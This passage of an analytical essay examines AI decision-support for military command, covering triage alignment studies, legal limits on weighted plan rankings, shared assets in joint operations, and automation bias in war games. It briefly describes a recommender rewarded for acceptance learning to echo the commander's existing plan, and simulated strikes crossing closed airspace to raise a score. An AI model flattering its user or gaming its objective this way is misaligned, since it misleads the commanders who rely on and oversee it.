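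*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no triage training. Participants trusted a synthetic decision-maker more when it made the same choice they had made in a similar case (odds ratio 1.87). The paper also suggests that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but the test of that combined effect was far from statistically significant.

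Cohn and colleagues then tested the idea on 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant link between alignment and trust. They blamed this partly on the questionnaire, which had about 12 dilemmas per attribute when an accurate profile seemed to need 30 to 50. In a follow-up with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not reliably for the one about patients' later quality of life. When the team rescored the same answers with a new method that compared each person with a larger reference group, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. Rescoring data after a disappointing result is a reasonable way to improve a measure, but it gives weaker evidence than a new experiment would.

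Better evidence comes from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, who tested 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- how far a medic takes patients' blame for the situation into account
- how far the medic favours patients from the same unit
- how much weight the medic gives to personal safety
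- whether the medic keeps searching for casualties or stays with those already found

Participants asked to choose between an aligned and an unaligned system chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. That equals the second phase's goal, which Kitware describes as an increase from 60 to 85 per cent.

The 85 per cent is impressive for a forced choice. The link with trust ratings was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Participants seem to have known which system they preferred without trusting it much more. The attributes also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which suggests the questionnaire measured something real. British medics went through a similar procedure in trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's science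 laboratory, Dstl, describes the trials but gives no results.

A commander could answer a dozen invented rescue dilemmas before an operation, which would probably reveal more about their priorities than asking them to assign weights. The triage studies don't test whether a profile built from triage questions helps predict how someone would run a rescue.

### Trusting a system that agrees

These studies measured whether people trusted a system that decided as they would have, not whether more patients would have lived. People may well trust such a system even when they and it are both wrong. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a medic who cares strongly about later quality of life might give a low priority to patients with severe disabilities, and that a system aligned with that medic would do the same, only faster. They want doctrine to limit how far a system may adapt to its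 user.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate to a system depends on the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it, as well as on whether it shares the user's values. A system could match the hurried commander's weights perfectly and still be useless because its figure for fog was wrong. Shared values may also make people check less. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, software used a questionnaire about medical experts' values to decide which patients it would triage itself. All the experts said they trusted its decisions, and two left patients with it without reading its explanations because they took too long to read.

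A worse problem can arise if the system is rewarded when the commander accepts its advice, because it will learn to recommend what the commander already planned to do. The system then records each acceptance as further evidence of the commander's preferences, and its list gradually narrows to the options the commander already favors, such as helicopters.

Designers can prevent some of this by keeping estimates separate from priorities. A commander's profile may change the weights, but the helicopter's chance of success should stay at 0.77 whoever is asking. This is easy to test: run one case under several profiles and see whether any estimate moves. The display could also show which plan would win under quite different weights. The hurried commander would then learn that a cautious colleague would send the boat, and could at least ask why. (What to do when both of them have authority over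 the same helicopter is a question for joint commands.)

### Whether civilian harm can be a weight

In a weighted ranking, a plan can make up for a poor score on one criterion with good scores on others, however heavily that criterion is weighted. That is acceptable for speed or fuel, but the law of armed conflict does not treat civilian lives this way.

Suppose the hostile patrol is moored among fishing boats, and someone proposes an air strike on the harbour before the helicopter goes in. The plan scores 0.90 for success, 0.9 for speed and 0.8 for the rescuers' safety. It scores 0.2 on a new factor, civilian safety, while the other plans score 1. The staff gives this factor a weight of 0.1 and reduces the other weights by a tenth to keep the total the same.

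| | Helicopter | Boat with fallback | Strike, then helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried commander | 0.807 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| Cautious commander | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.794 |

The strike ranks first for both commanders. A weight of 0.12 would put it second for both, so what happens to the fishermen depends on a difference of 0.02 in a weight that somebody probably set without much thought.

The legal tests are different. The law forbids attacking the fishermen themselves, whatever the advantage. The patrol is a lawful target, but attacking it is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains both rules. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the underlying principles.

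The software should remove any plan that violates an outright prohibition before scoring starts. ARAKNID could do this when it checks fuel. Prohibitions should not go in its category of constraint violations, because someone can waive those limits, and no commander can waive the ban on attacking civilians. The simulated air strikes that crossed closed airspace for a better score are another reason to remove such plans before scoring.

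Proportionality is harder because it compares expected civilian harm with the advantage expected from the particular attack, and "excessive" has no agreed formula. Neither a fixed limit nor a fixed weight on civilian deaths can capture that comparison. A ceiling of, say, five expected civilian deaths would allow four for a trivial gain and might forbid six when a whole town was at stake. Software can help by estimating how many people are in the harbour, how far the blast would reach and how much the strike would help the rescue. A commander with legal advice then has to decide on each plan, and the system should record the decision and the reasons.

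The cyber study shows the risk of including this judgement in a weighted total. Maathuis makes proportionality one of six weighted criteria and the legal adviser one of three people whose opinions the software averages. If the legal adviser considered an operation unlawful, the other two opinions could outweigh that one, and a good score for surprise could offset it. The top-ranked operation disables a civilian pumping station. That may be lawful, depending on what the station supplies and how long it is out of action, but the operation's 41.8 per cent share of the preference is not evidence either way.

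The ranking should still account for civilian harm after unlawful plans have been removed. Commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians even in a proportionate attack, and where two targets offer a similar military advantage, the protocol requires them to choose the one that endangers civilians less. A rescue plan with no strike should therefore rank above one with a lawful strike that adds little. A weight on civilian harm or a tie-break rule can produce that order.

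The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which medics treat the wounded, and this rule bears on In the Moment. Two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, blame for the situation and membership of the medic's own unit, are not medical reasons. Knowing that medics differ on them is valuable, but a system that put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded prisoner because its user would have done so would copy a breach of the convention. Such attributes could at most decide between patients with equally urgent needs, and even then the convention rules out discrimination by nationality.

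Plans that fail a legal check should stay visible, with the reason beside them, because the facts may change. If the fishing boats leave at dawn, the strike may become lawful, and the staff will want to judge it again. It is more dangerous when a change makes a plan unlawful and the filter misses it. If the latest picture of the harbour is six hours old and shows it empty, but boats have since arrived, the filter will pass a plan it should have stopped.

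## Shared assets and several commanders in joint operations

In a joint operation, the commander who wants a helicopter often doesn't control it. Suppose a rescue commander has to recover a stranded crew. A naval commander supplies a boat, and the medical evacuation commander controls the helicopter, which a field hospital is waiting for. All three answer to a joint commander. If the rescue commander's software ranks "send the helicopter" first, it is recommending something the rescue commander has no power to order.

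### Sense, make sense, act

JADC2 divides command into three activities. To *sense* is to collect data from every service's sensors in every domain. To *make sense* is to combine and analyse the data, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes AI as central to this step. To *act* is to choose a response and send the orders. In the rescue, an Air Force drone might spot the crew. Software would match the sighting with the positions of the boat, the helicopter and the hostile patrol. The order would then go directly to whichever craft the commander chose.

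Staffs still do much of this by hand. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes analysts who read data off several screens and type it into another system (*Defense Command and Control*, 2025). JADC2 began in 2019 as a plan to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider that idea unrealistic. The Pentagon presents JADC2 as a concept to guide what the services buy, not as a system in itself. *Why ‘JADC2’ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Pentagon added "combined" to the name in 2023 to signal that American forces fight alongside allies.

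In October 2024 the team that coordinates work on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) listed twelve functions for its systems. The systems should generate courses of action and select the optimal ones, manage authorities such as rules of engagement, and include allied forces in the plans. They should also pass on mission-type orders, which state the aim and leave the method to the subordinate. The list does not define whose priorities make a plan "optimal", which is the hard part when the crew and the helicopter are under different commanders.

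### What exists by late 2026

GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that officials were still defining CJADC2. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a "minimum viable" version, according to Demarest's *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (2024). But in 2025 GAO found that the services and commands were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a programme, as did at least eight of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or provide a worldwide service such as transport. Officials at several of these commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2.

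GAO recommended developing a framework to guide investment and measure progress, creating a way to share lessons from experiments, and addressing obstacles such as excessive classification. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026.

Some of the experiments produced useful results. In one, the Pentagon's AI office joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once where a proposed course of action would run into supply trouble. Previously, they had asked operations and logistics planners separately and combined the answers in slides. This is less ambitious than the original slogan, but ranking a boat against a helicopter depends far more on this kind of connection than on linking every sensor.

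Maven has come closest to being the shared system. *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson) reports that every combatant command was using it by March 2026. That month the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Having one widely used system partly addresses the isolation GAO described. But it also makes more pressing the worry GAO found among officials that the Pentagon could become locked in to particular vendors.

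The Army is building its own network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes in four layers:

- Transport moves data by radio and satellite.
- Infrastructure stores and processes the data, with or without a connection to the cloud.
- The data layer gives every application a common source.
- The application layer holds the tools that commanders and soldiers use.

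Software that recommends plans would sit in the top layer and depend on the other three.

About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army then declared it ready to scale, though the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" (Army Times, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Some of the hardware struggled in the heat, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). III Armored Corps is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to start receiving all four layers in October.

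The pace of the remaining rollout depends on funding. Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the I Corps commander hopes to equip the whole formation by September 2027, but that Congress had not yet approved the funds in October. The Army has asked for $904 million for the year and given the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion for the shared data software. It tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get the system each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost, so nobody can say whether the goal is realistic.

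The Army's two test divisions started with different software. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reports a plan to put them on one system by the end of 2026. If two divisions of one service need a special effort to share an operational picture, a ranking that the Army, Navy and Air Force all rely on is probably years away.

### Why the commanders disagree

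The four commanders in the rescue would disagree even with better data, because they are responsible for different things. The rescue commander thinks about the crew. The evacuation commander thinks about the patient and the next call, which could come while the helicopter is away. The joint commander may need the same helicopter for a landing tomorrow that neither of them knows about. The naval commander may rank the boat's safety above everything, because no other boat can guard the harbour.

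Their formal roles also change with the task. A joint commander normally names one *supported* commander for each task and tells others to support that officer. The evacuation commander might support the rescue commander for the rescue, but it could be the other way round for the patient. Because both tasks are going on at once, software that stores a single order of precedence for the whole operation will get one of the two requests wrong.

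It isn't clear what team structure designers should assume. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked twelve people with military backgrounds and command-and-control experience how JADC2 teams are structured. Five said they did not know. Another five described some kind of matrix, with domains such as sea and air along one side and functions such as intelligence or missile defence along the other. On authority, six thought the teams were hierarchical, three described mostly parallel authority under a clear director, and three did not know enough to say.

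All twelve worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey, and the researchers told them to draw on their general experience if they did not know JADC2. Their answers are weak evidence of what officers in general think. The difference between the answers still matters for the software, because the joint commander's priorities can settle the ranking in a hierarchy, while in a matrix the head of air operations and the head of medical services could both have a legitimate claim to the helicopter.

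### Adding up the commanders' scores

A designer might try to satisfy all the commanders by having each score every plan and then adding up the scores. In the next table, the rescue commander scores each plan by the crew's chance of recovery and the evacuation commander by the patient's. The patient can safely wait for news of the boat. A helicopter that goes to the beach first still has a 0.40 chance of evacuating the patient. This figure, like the others, is invented.

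| Plan | Rescue commander | Evacuation commander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both craft go for the crew, then the helicopter goes for the patient | **0.93** | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| The boat goes for the crew and the helicopter flies the patient at once | 0.70 | **0.75** | 1.45 |
| The boat goes for the crew with the helicopter in reserve, then the helicopter flies the patient | 0.79 | 0.70 | **1.49** |

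The reserve plan gives the most expected successes, although neither commander ranks it first. It stays ahead as long as the joint commander values the crew between about 0.6 and 2.1 times as much as the patient, so a rough statement of the joint commander's priorities would be enough to choose it. But if the screen only labelled it "recommended", each commander would think the other had asked for it.

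Adding scores also rewards commanders for slight pessimism. If the evacuation commander gives the reserve plan 0.65 instead of 0.70, its total drops to 1.44 and the plan that flies the patient at once wins. The commander could do this honestly, by taking a slightly gloomy view of how long the patient can wait, and few people outside the hospital could check that estimate. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure for combining people's preferences will sometimes reward misreporting if it involves no chance and can produce three or more outcomes, unless one person's choice always prevails. In the armed forces, the joint commander is that person, so it makes sense to show that officer the whole table, with the sum as one column among several.

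The sum is meaningful here only because both columns are chances of success. If each commander scored plans using private weights for speed, safety and so on, 0.1 on one commander's scale would have no fixed relation to 0.1 on the other's, and the total would be hard to interpret.

Giving each commander a separate ranking avoids these problems but can again lead both staffs to ask for the same helicopter. A better arrangement is for all the commanders to rank the same joint plans using the same estimates. They will still disagree, but they can see whether they disagree about the patient's condition or about what matters most.

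### ARAKNID's liaison agents

The design of ARAKNID, the template-based planner, accounts for asset ownership. *Recommender System Metaheuristic for Optimizing Decision-Making Computation* describes three kinds of software agent. A *consumer agent* provides the screen where a user requests an effect. A *supplier agent* runs on a craft or connects to the network that controls it. *Virtual liaisons* sit between these two and are modelled on the liaison officers who coordinate the use of forces between services. Each liaison has authority over a certain set of assets and can commit them to plans.

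The rescue might go through the system like this:

1. The rescue commander's staff requests the recovery of the crew. The request carries a type, "rescue", and a priority on a five-point scale.
2. The navy's liaison finds a play that uses the boat. The evacuation commander's liaison finds one that uses the helicopter.
3. Each liaison checks that its plan is feasible.
4. The helicopter plan loses points for opportunity cost, and more if it needs a waiver to override a lower-priority mission.
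5. The system ranks the plans and shows the rescue commander the best ones.

This is a sensible way to find out what is available without giving every headquarters control of everything. Its weak point is the last step, where the system ranks the plans by the *requester's* preferences. The evacuation commander's interests count only through the opportunity cost and the waiver, and the rescue commander's settings determine how much weight those get. If the rescue commander gives them little weight, the system will rank the helicopter first however badly the hospital needs it.

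Scoring the waiver is also a mistake, for much the same reason as scoring a breach of the law. A fast flight can offset the missing permission in the total score, but the plan still needs that permission. It would be clearer to list the helicopter plan under a heading such as "needs the evacuation commander's consent" and to note beside it that the patient's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.30 if the boat has to do the evacuation.

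### Who may take the helicopter

The simplest rule for overriding a mission is to give the asset to the mission with the higher priority. Suppose 1 is the most urgent priority, the rescue has priority 2, and the evacuation has priority 3. The rescue then gets the helicopter, even though the patient loses far more than the crew gains. Priority numbers rank tasks but do not measure how much more one matters than another, or how much the asset would help each. Requesters who set their own numbers will also soon mark everything as urgent.

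Higher commanders can pass down criteria for ranking tasks instead of just a number. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a system in which a coordinating agent splits each request among specialised agents. The system can help rank competing tasks by criteria the command has already set, such as how critical a task is, how long the opportunity will last and which assets are free. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. Ranking by preset criteria is quick and keeps the joint commander's priorities in force while the commander is asleep. However, criteria set in the morning may not suit a later request, such as one for a patient who can wait one hour but not three.

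Negotiation between equals handles such details better. *Cyber C2* (2024), a paper on cyberspace operations, proposes writing a commander's intent and the limits of each subordinate's authority in a form that software can interpret, such as a set of goals. The people or programs holding those goals would then allocate, negotiate and deconflict their activities among themselves. In the rescue, "keep a way of moving the badly hurt" could become a rule that one aircraft must always be able to reach the hospital within thirty minutes. The evacuation side could offer the helicopter whenever the rule would still be met without it, or in exchange for another aircraft standing by.

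Bargaining takes time, though, and delay favors the evacuation commander, who already has the helicopter and gets the preferred plan by doing nothing. Meanwhile, the crew's chances get worse every minute. Negotiation therefore needs a deadline, after which the joint commander decides. If the latest useful launch is at 17:15, a refusal at 17:10 leaves too little time to appeal.

The joint commander can also include authority to launch in the branch plan before the boat sails. If the boat fails and the hospital reports the patient stable, the rescue commander may then launch the helicopter until 17:15 without having to reach the evacuation commander over a bad radio link. The helicopter's owner should still be able to object, because the owner may have information that the software lacks. For instance, the First Geneva Convention protects medical aircraft that forces use exclusively for medical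 work. A helicopter flying under the red cross could not fetch an uninjured crew under that protection, and an optimiser that treats it like any other aircraft would not account for this.

### When the boat belongs to an ally

Suppose now that the boat belongs to an ally whose government has forbidden its crews to enter waters near the hostile coast. Such a restriction is called a national caveat. It rules out the boat plan entirely unless that government agrees to an exception, and the joint commander cannot overrule that government.

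Observers disagree about whether AI will make it easier for allies to fight together. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* suggests that AI may finally make multinational forces more cohesive, where differing procedures, doctrines and caveats have always slowed them down. Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that AI will make cooperation harder because some allies will have it and others will not, which complicates sharing burdens and linking forces.

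CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, examines four uses of decision-support software with allies: building a common picture of the battlefield, supporting decisions about targets, speeding up the release of secret information to partners, and translating. It finds advantages in all four. Staffs currently track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", but software could easily flag a plan that breaks a caveat before a planner spends an hour on it. Language misunderstandings have also contributed to near-fatal incidents.

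CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, set different security standards, and do not fully trust one another or the software. Some allies face a backlash at home over contracts with American firms such as Palantir, which makes Maven. Recent US government actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about whether American suppliers are reliable, and several countries now want "sovereign" AI of their own. If each ally uses a separate system, the boat and the helicopter may get conflicting recommendations from software that no shared headquarters can inspect.

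NATO's experience is more encouraging. It acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Security approval can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO Maven received initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. A determined bureaucracy can therefore move quickly, although persuading 32 governments to relax their caveats is still harder than approving software.

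Secrecy also affects the advice. If the patrol's position comes from a source that the ally isn't allowed to know about, the ally's screen will show the direct route as safe, and the joint commander's will show it as dangerous. The skipper then gets an order to take a long detour for no visible reason. The system could at least show the skipper a notice that there is information it cannot release, so that the detour doesn't look like a software fault.

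### Whether shared tools centralise command

One of the twelve people in the 2023 survey remarked that JADC2 might lead to more centralised decisions. There is good reason to expect this, because the gains from sharing assets come from comparing tasks across commands. No single subordinate can see all the tasks, so the joint headquarters is the natural place to compare them. A general who can watch a boat on a screen, with software proposing a better use for it, will also be tempted to overrule the skipper.

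The official intention is the reverse. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), an announcement of the July results, describes NGC2 as giving modern applications and AI to every level from soldier to corps. CJADC2's listed functions include decentralised execution through mission-type orders. An evacuation commander who could see the crew's position and the joint commander's intent might offer the helicopter without being asked. A skipper with a copy of the plan and the software on board could plan a new route after losing contact.

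These are statements of purpose, and one survey answer is little evidence for the opposite view. The same network can support either way of commanding, depending on who has permission to commit an asset rather than just see it. A headquarters can change those permissions in a minute, which is a reason to write them in the joint commander's order, where subordinates can see them, instead of leaving them in the software's settings.

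Communications limit how far centralisation can safely go. If the helicopter moves from hospital to beach and back on instructions from the joint headquarters, the plan fails as soon as the enemy jams the link. After a test in early 2026, Army evaluators reported that NGC2's communications were resilient but had not been stressed to full capacity. They planned to examine next how the system behaves with poor or no connections.

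Exercises could directly test whether the software centralises command. Evaluators could compare how often a higher headquarters overrides a subordinate's choices before and after a unit gets the system. They could then cut the link between them and see whether subordinates still act in line with the commander's intent. If overrides rise sharply and units stop when the link goes down, the software is centralising command, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

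## How commanders and staffs use the advice

Even a joint commander with authority over both craft has to decide how far to rely on the software. Suppose that at 15:30 it ranks three plans for the stranded crew: the boat with the helicopter in reserve (0.79), the helicopter (0.77) and the boat alone (0.70).

### From the screen to the order

The operations officer sees the ranking first, ideally with the age and source of each figure. A lead of two percentage points is weak evidence for the top option, so the staff looks for an input that could reverse the ranking. The logistics officer radios the skipper and learns that the boat has less fuel than the database shows. The intelligence officer notices that the patrol's position is two hours old. Someone also has to call the hospital, because these figures cover only the crew.

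Next, the staff changes the boat's departure time, because the boat can still make the return trip but can no longer wait offshore. The software then recalculates the estimate. The new display should mark which figures a person has corrected, so the commander can tell which parts of the estimate someone has checked.

The commander signs the final order and is responsible for putting the boat's crew in danger, tying up the helicopter until 17:15 and making the patient wait. The staff should file the order with a short record of what the software recommended, what they changed and why the commander agreed.

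### Relying too much or too little

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The staff follows it | Correct use | Over-reliance |
| The staff rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. A person with calibrated trust relies on the software about as much as its accuracy deserves. (This differs from the calibration of a success estimate, which is a property of the forecasts.)

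People have died both when military units deferred too readily to automated systems and when they rejected correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents in 2003, in which three people died, in part to errors in the Patriot air-defence system's tracking and identification and to units' habit of deferring to its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

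Nobody in a headquarters knows at the time which column of the table they are in. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that research on trust mostly explains how people come to rely on software and is less help in judging whether a particular recommendation deserves that reliance. Even hindsight may not settle the question, because, as Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit*, a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Experimenters therefore tend to use tasks with a known right answer, which lets them measure reliance but leaves out much of what makes planning hard.

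### Showing the situation or explaining the algorithm

Two ways to help people judge a recommendation are to show them the situation the software is working from and to explain how it reached its answer. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), a study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared the two. The 180 participants were adults in the United States recruited online. They were not officers, and the task required no relevant experience.

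Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on Mars or abort. There were four groups:

| Group | Saw the task's context | Saw the AI's explanation | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | Earlier experiments |
| Context | Yes | No | Earlier experiments |
| Explanation | No | Yes | New |
| Both | Yes | Yes | New |

A landing went like this:

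1. Participants in the context groups looked at three screens showing position, weather and entry angle. They judged whether conditions were safe enough, then learned whether the AI agreed.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed descent, covering things such as speed and heating, and made a first decision. Half the treatments also required people to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain.
3. The AI gave its recommendation. In the explanation groups, one sentence named the charts that supposedly supported it.
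4. The participant made the final decision, with no time limit.

Each person did ten landings after getting at least five of six practice landings right. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Its responses were fixed in advance, so everyone faced the same errors.

The baseline group made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time, and the three aided groups did so about 80 per cent of the time. That improvement was statistically significant, but the aided groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The four groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they ended up agreeing with the AI (p = 0.11). With either kind of help, people still agreed with the AI in roughly four out of ten cases where it was wrong.

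Participants who saw only the explanation changed their first answer to match the AI's slightly more often than those who saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh also report that people with the context were better at working out when the AI failed, consistent with an earlier experiment in their series. The evidence on changed answers is weaker than reported, because the paper gives p < 0.0001 but its test statistic, F(3,172) = 3.47, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

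A likely reason for the difference is that the explanation always supported the AI's recommendation, even a wrong one, while the context gave people something to check the recommendation against. But the experiment's design also favored context. The AI failed in certain weather, which the context screens showed, and its assessment of the conditions was always correct, even when its later recommendation was not. A rescue staff would seldom have a screen that showed what made its software fail.

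The groups' ratings of trust in the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly, so asking officers whether they trust a system may not reveal how much they defer to it. People in the baseline group took only about three seconds per landing, although they were under no time pressure. The other groups took longer, mostly because they marked the charts one by one.

For the rescue, context would be a map showing the fog, the patrol and the hospital's request. An explanation would be a sentence such as "The boat ranks first because fog may ground the helicopter." The staff can use both, but showing the map first would be sensible.

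### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simpler military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Control rounds had no advice.

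Reliance on AI advice rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who got every practice round wrong also changed their answers more often after AI advice than those with perfect scores, over 25 per cent of the time against 18 per cent.

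The curve shows how often people changed their answers, and good advice should lead people to change wrong answers to right ones. The curve alone therefore can't show that people in the middle were biased. Its upper end also depends on few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as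 often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the civilians.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs.

The study's other main result is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the 45 per cent appears to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

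Better evidence of aversion comes from a study whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*. Researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when an attack would cause much collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

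Explanations made people more willing to accept advice in both the Israeli and the Georgia experiments. That helps if they were rejecting good advice and does harm if the advice is bad. A single rate of automation bias also looks implausible given these results. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were wrong, several times the rate among cadets or young civilians. A headquarters would therefore have to measure the rate among its own staff on its own tasks. Attitude surveys, such as Lushenko's survey of American war-college officers in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), can show what makes officers say they trust AI, but not whether they would catch a bad plan.

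### What happened in war games

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits.

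The players found the flaw thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call the problem anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

In another exercise that month, students training as Army strategists proposed American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they hadn't simply copied it. But it left out Taiwan, which the AI never mentioned either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to a possibility that has no precedent in its data. That is far too much to infer from one omission by an older model, particularly when the students made the same omission. The practical danger is that if the staff and the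 software overlook the same thing, their agreement will look like confirmation. Omissions were also the most common problem in MA-Bench, where they made up most of the failures in the models' briefs.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no comparison team or error count, so the games show that a staff can anchor on a bad plan, but not how often that happens.

Learning from a bad plan is also difficult when several advisers contributed to it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (March 2026), Parakh and Feigh reported an experiment in which people commanded a naval force with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided five aircraft between the two tasks in games of up to seven minutes. They made one decision a minute and had thirty seconds for each. Thirty people took part, and the analysis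 covers 26 of them, who played six games each.

The defensive adviser recommended sending aircraft immediately and in batches, although sending them later and gradually tended to score better. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after bad games players often delayed their attacks and left the poor defence unchanged. They did this much less after good games, and the interaction between outcome and change of timing was significant (p = 0.002). Large losses also led players to choose more cautious strategies overall, a moderate effect (r = −0.30, p = 0.04). After milder results, the effect was smaller and not significant (r = −0.17, p = 0.14).

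In the rescue, this would be like losing the boat because of a bad fuel estimate and responding by launching the helicopter earlier next time. Parakh and Feigh infer from the players' moves that they blamed the wrong thing, and do not analyse what the players said about the advisers. They also judged strategies against what had scored best in these games, which may not be the best possible strategy. The study had 26 players and ran several related tests, so the result needs repeating. Still, the result fits a real difficulty, because a commander sees only the end of an operation to which many recommendations contributed.

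### Is the human decision only nominal?

Kahn and colleagues mention scholars who warn that decision-support systems could turn active decision-makers into passive recipients of what an algorithm produces. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person has too little time to check the recommendation.
2. The person sees only options that the software generated and ranked.
3. People who cannot check a ranking usually take the first option.
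4. If a person would have approved whatever came first, the approval contributes nothing.
5. The software has therefore made the decision, whoever signs the order.

Premise 1 is true of only some decisions. An air-defence crew may have only seconds, but the rescue staff has until 17:15, and software that drafts a plan quickly could leave more time for checking it. But people don't necessarily use the time they have, as the three-second decisions in the Mars experiment show. A commander can also use up the saved time by demanding more recommendations per hour.

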